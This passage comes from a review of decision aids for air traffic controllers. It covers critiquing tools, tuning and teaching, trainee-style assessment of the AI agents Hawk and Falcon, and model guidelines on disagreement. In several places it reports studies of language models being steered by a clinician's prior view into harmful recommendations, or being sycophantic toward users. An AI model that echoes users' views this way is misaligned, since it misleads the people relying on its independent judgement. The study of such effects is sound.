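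*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of a critiquing program with hospital laboratory staff, who identified antibodies in patients' blood to determine what donor blood was safe to give. Staff worked on screen much as they would on paper, and the program alerted them when they made a questionable inference or skipped a check. On cases the program's knowledge covered, staff who used it made no wrong identifications, while a comparison group without it made errors. On a case beyond its knowledge, staff who used it did no worse than the comparison group.

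The two experiments support the same conclusion, but neither compared a critic with a recommender on the same task. The pilots' sketching tool calculated the consequences of a plan without judging it, and the laboratory study compared a critic with no critic.

A critic can also miss much of the value of an unfamiliar method. Suppose that in 12 of 100 conflicts the aid has a better solution than the controller, but her plan is unsafe in only 4 of those 12. A critic that objects only to unsafe plans would leave her with the worse plan in the other 8. If it objected every time its own solution looked better, it would interrupt her much more often, and she might start ignoring it as people ignore false alarms.

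For language models, the nearest comparison is between having the model give a first opinion and having it give a second. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which both arrangements improved clinicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. However, clinicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

A second opinion from a language model may also depend on the first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the clinician can paste in an assessment before the model starts, and the model analyses the case independently if the clinician declines. As the title indicates, the clinician's view can make the model's recommendations better or worse. A critic built on such a model should therefore assess the traffic before it reads the controller's plan, because otherwise it may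 overlook the same third aircraft that she did.

### Starting with familiar advice and letting controllers tune it

Starting with advice that matches the controller's methods and widening it later is meant to reduce disuse early on, when she has little evidence about the aid. This remains a proposal. The MAHALO trials did not test a gradual move from familiar to unfamiliar solutions, because the researchers varied the order in which controllers saw each kind of advice.

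A staged aid would need to provide evidence about its own solutions before it relied on them, because recommendations that match the controller's plan don't show how well those solutions work. Suppose that one in ten of its first 200 recommendations differed from her plan, and a simulator later showed her how both plans would have turned out. If the aid's plan worked in all 20 cases, she could be 95% confident that such plans fail less than about 14% of the time. During the first stage, however, she would go without most of the aid's better solutions.

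In their report on MAHALO, Westin and colleagues suggest future research on letting controllers set a parameter of an aid that otherwise optimises its advice. They consider separation distance the most promising parameter, because controllers responded better to optimised advice when it aimed for a separation close to the one they usually kept. A controller who prefers 7 miles could set that distance, and the aid would look for the most efficient solution that met it.

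Having the controller and the aid use the same margin is meant to reduce one kind of under-reliance, in which she rejects or alters a sound plan because its margin is wider or narrower than she likes. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to come from facts or method, so it deserves more of her attention.

A preferred margin can also be based on a mistake. If the controller leaves 6 miles because she underestimates how far the wind will push an aircraft, tuning the aid to 6 miles builds the same error into its advice. Designers could limit this danger by setting a minimum margin that rises with forecast uncertainty and by showing her how each setting affects the risk. This project has not tested the setting or these safeguards, so their effect on reliance is unknown.

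### Teaching the unfamiliar method

Tuning the aid reduces the difference between its approach and the controller's. Training could also reduce it, by teaching her when a speed change works better than a turn. This could reduce both errors, because she could judge the advice itself instead of relying only on the aid's record. She might also notice sooner when an unfamiliar plan was failing.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for teachable ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns, or concepts, that helped to explain its choice of moves. They kept only concepts that were more characteristic of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The second test removed patterns that might have predicted AlphaZero's moves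 but would not have helped a student.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The result suggests that even top experts can learn from a method that people did not devise. But the study was very small, and without a comparison group, practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The players learned to choose better moves themselves, which is different from learning when to accept a program's advice.

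A control centre could copy the procedure. The controller would solve a set of simulated conflicts, see the aid's solutions and their outcomes, and then face new conflicts in which the same kind of speed change sometimes works and sometimes fails. The failures matter because an air traffic aid may have faults that a controller should not learn, whereas AlphaZero was much stronger than its students. If she learned to reason exactly as the aid does, she would be more likely to share its errors and less able to catch them.

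### Testing an aid as a trainee

Controllers can calibrate their trust in an aid more easily if someone has already tested what it does well. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) adapts the assessment that NATS, the British air traffic service, uses for new trainees. Instructors watched each AI agent control traffic in three half-hour simulated exercises and wrote reports on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then gave the overall grades.

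The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes that are safe and meet each aircraft's exit conditions.

| Agent and test date | Met the standard in | Fell short in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
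| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The safety grades reflected a problem that a count of losses of separation would have missed. Assessors found no case in which Falcon let aircraft come too close, and they noted that Hawk also maintained separation. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and both agents sometimes gave instructions that left safety dependent on a later correction.

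The controlling grades are harder to interpret. In the individual exercises, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for technique, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to Hawk's more recognisable methods. Falcon favoured highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. A low mark could mean that a method is difficult to supervise, or only that instructors don't teach it. The written reports are more useful than the grade here because they can include the reason for the mark.

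To check whether instructors applied the standard consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them assess each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. The instructors' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59 and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. This is reasonable agreement, but not enough to treat one instructor's score as decisive.

Separate grades for each function encourage controllers to trust an agent more in some functions than in others. A controller told that Hawk is satisfactory at coordination but unsatisfactory at safety knows more about where to check it than she would from a single accuracy figure. The agents in this study controlled the traffic themselves, so nobody tested whether such grades change how controllers rely on advice. Designing the method was also laborious, taking a year of workshops with controllers and instructors.

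A human standard is also designed for human candidates, whose success in three exercises suggests that they will cope with similar traffic. A learned system with uneven abilities would need many more exercises, including easy ones that examiners would not normally set.

### What developers ask a model to do when it disagrees

Developers of general-purpose models publish guidelines that cover disagreement with the user. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell a model not to change its position merely to agree with the user, and to keep the facts in its answer the same however the user frames the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give honest opinions, express calibrated confidence, and point out when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting the user's final decision.

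Some evidence supports having a model hold its position. Naveed and Fain found that their model was right more often after repeated challenges when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice narrowed differences of opinion less when the model was more sycophantic. But users rated the accuracy-first model lower, so a developer who has a model hold its position may lose some user approval.

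The evidence for stating confidence is weaker. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers but did not help them improve their own. Leaving the final decision to users protects their authority, but the experiments on over-reliance show that they may still use the advice badly. None of these studies compared people using a model trained on either set of guidelines with people using the same model trained without them.

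Neither document makes it a general rule that users should answer before seeing the model's view, though in conversation they often do. A controller who asks a model whether she should turn B behind A has already formed a plan, but sharing it may bias the model's answer towards it. She would get a more independent opinion by describing the traffic and asking for a solution before revealing her own.
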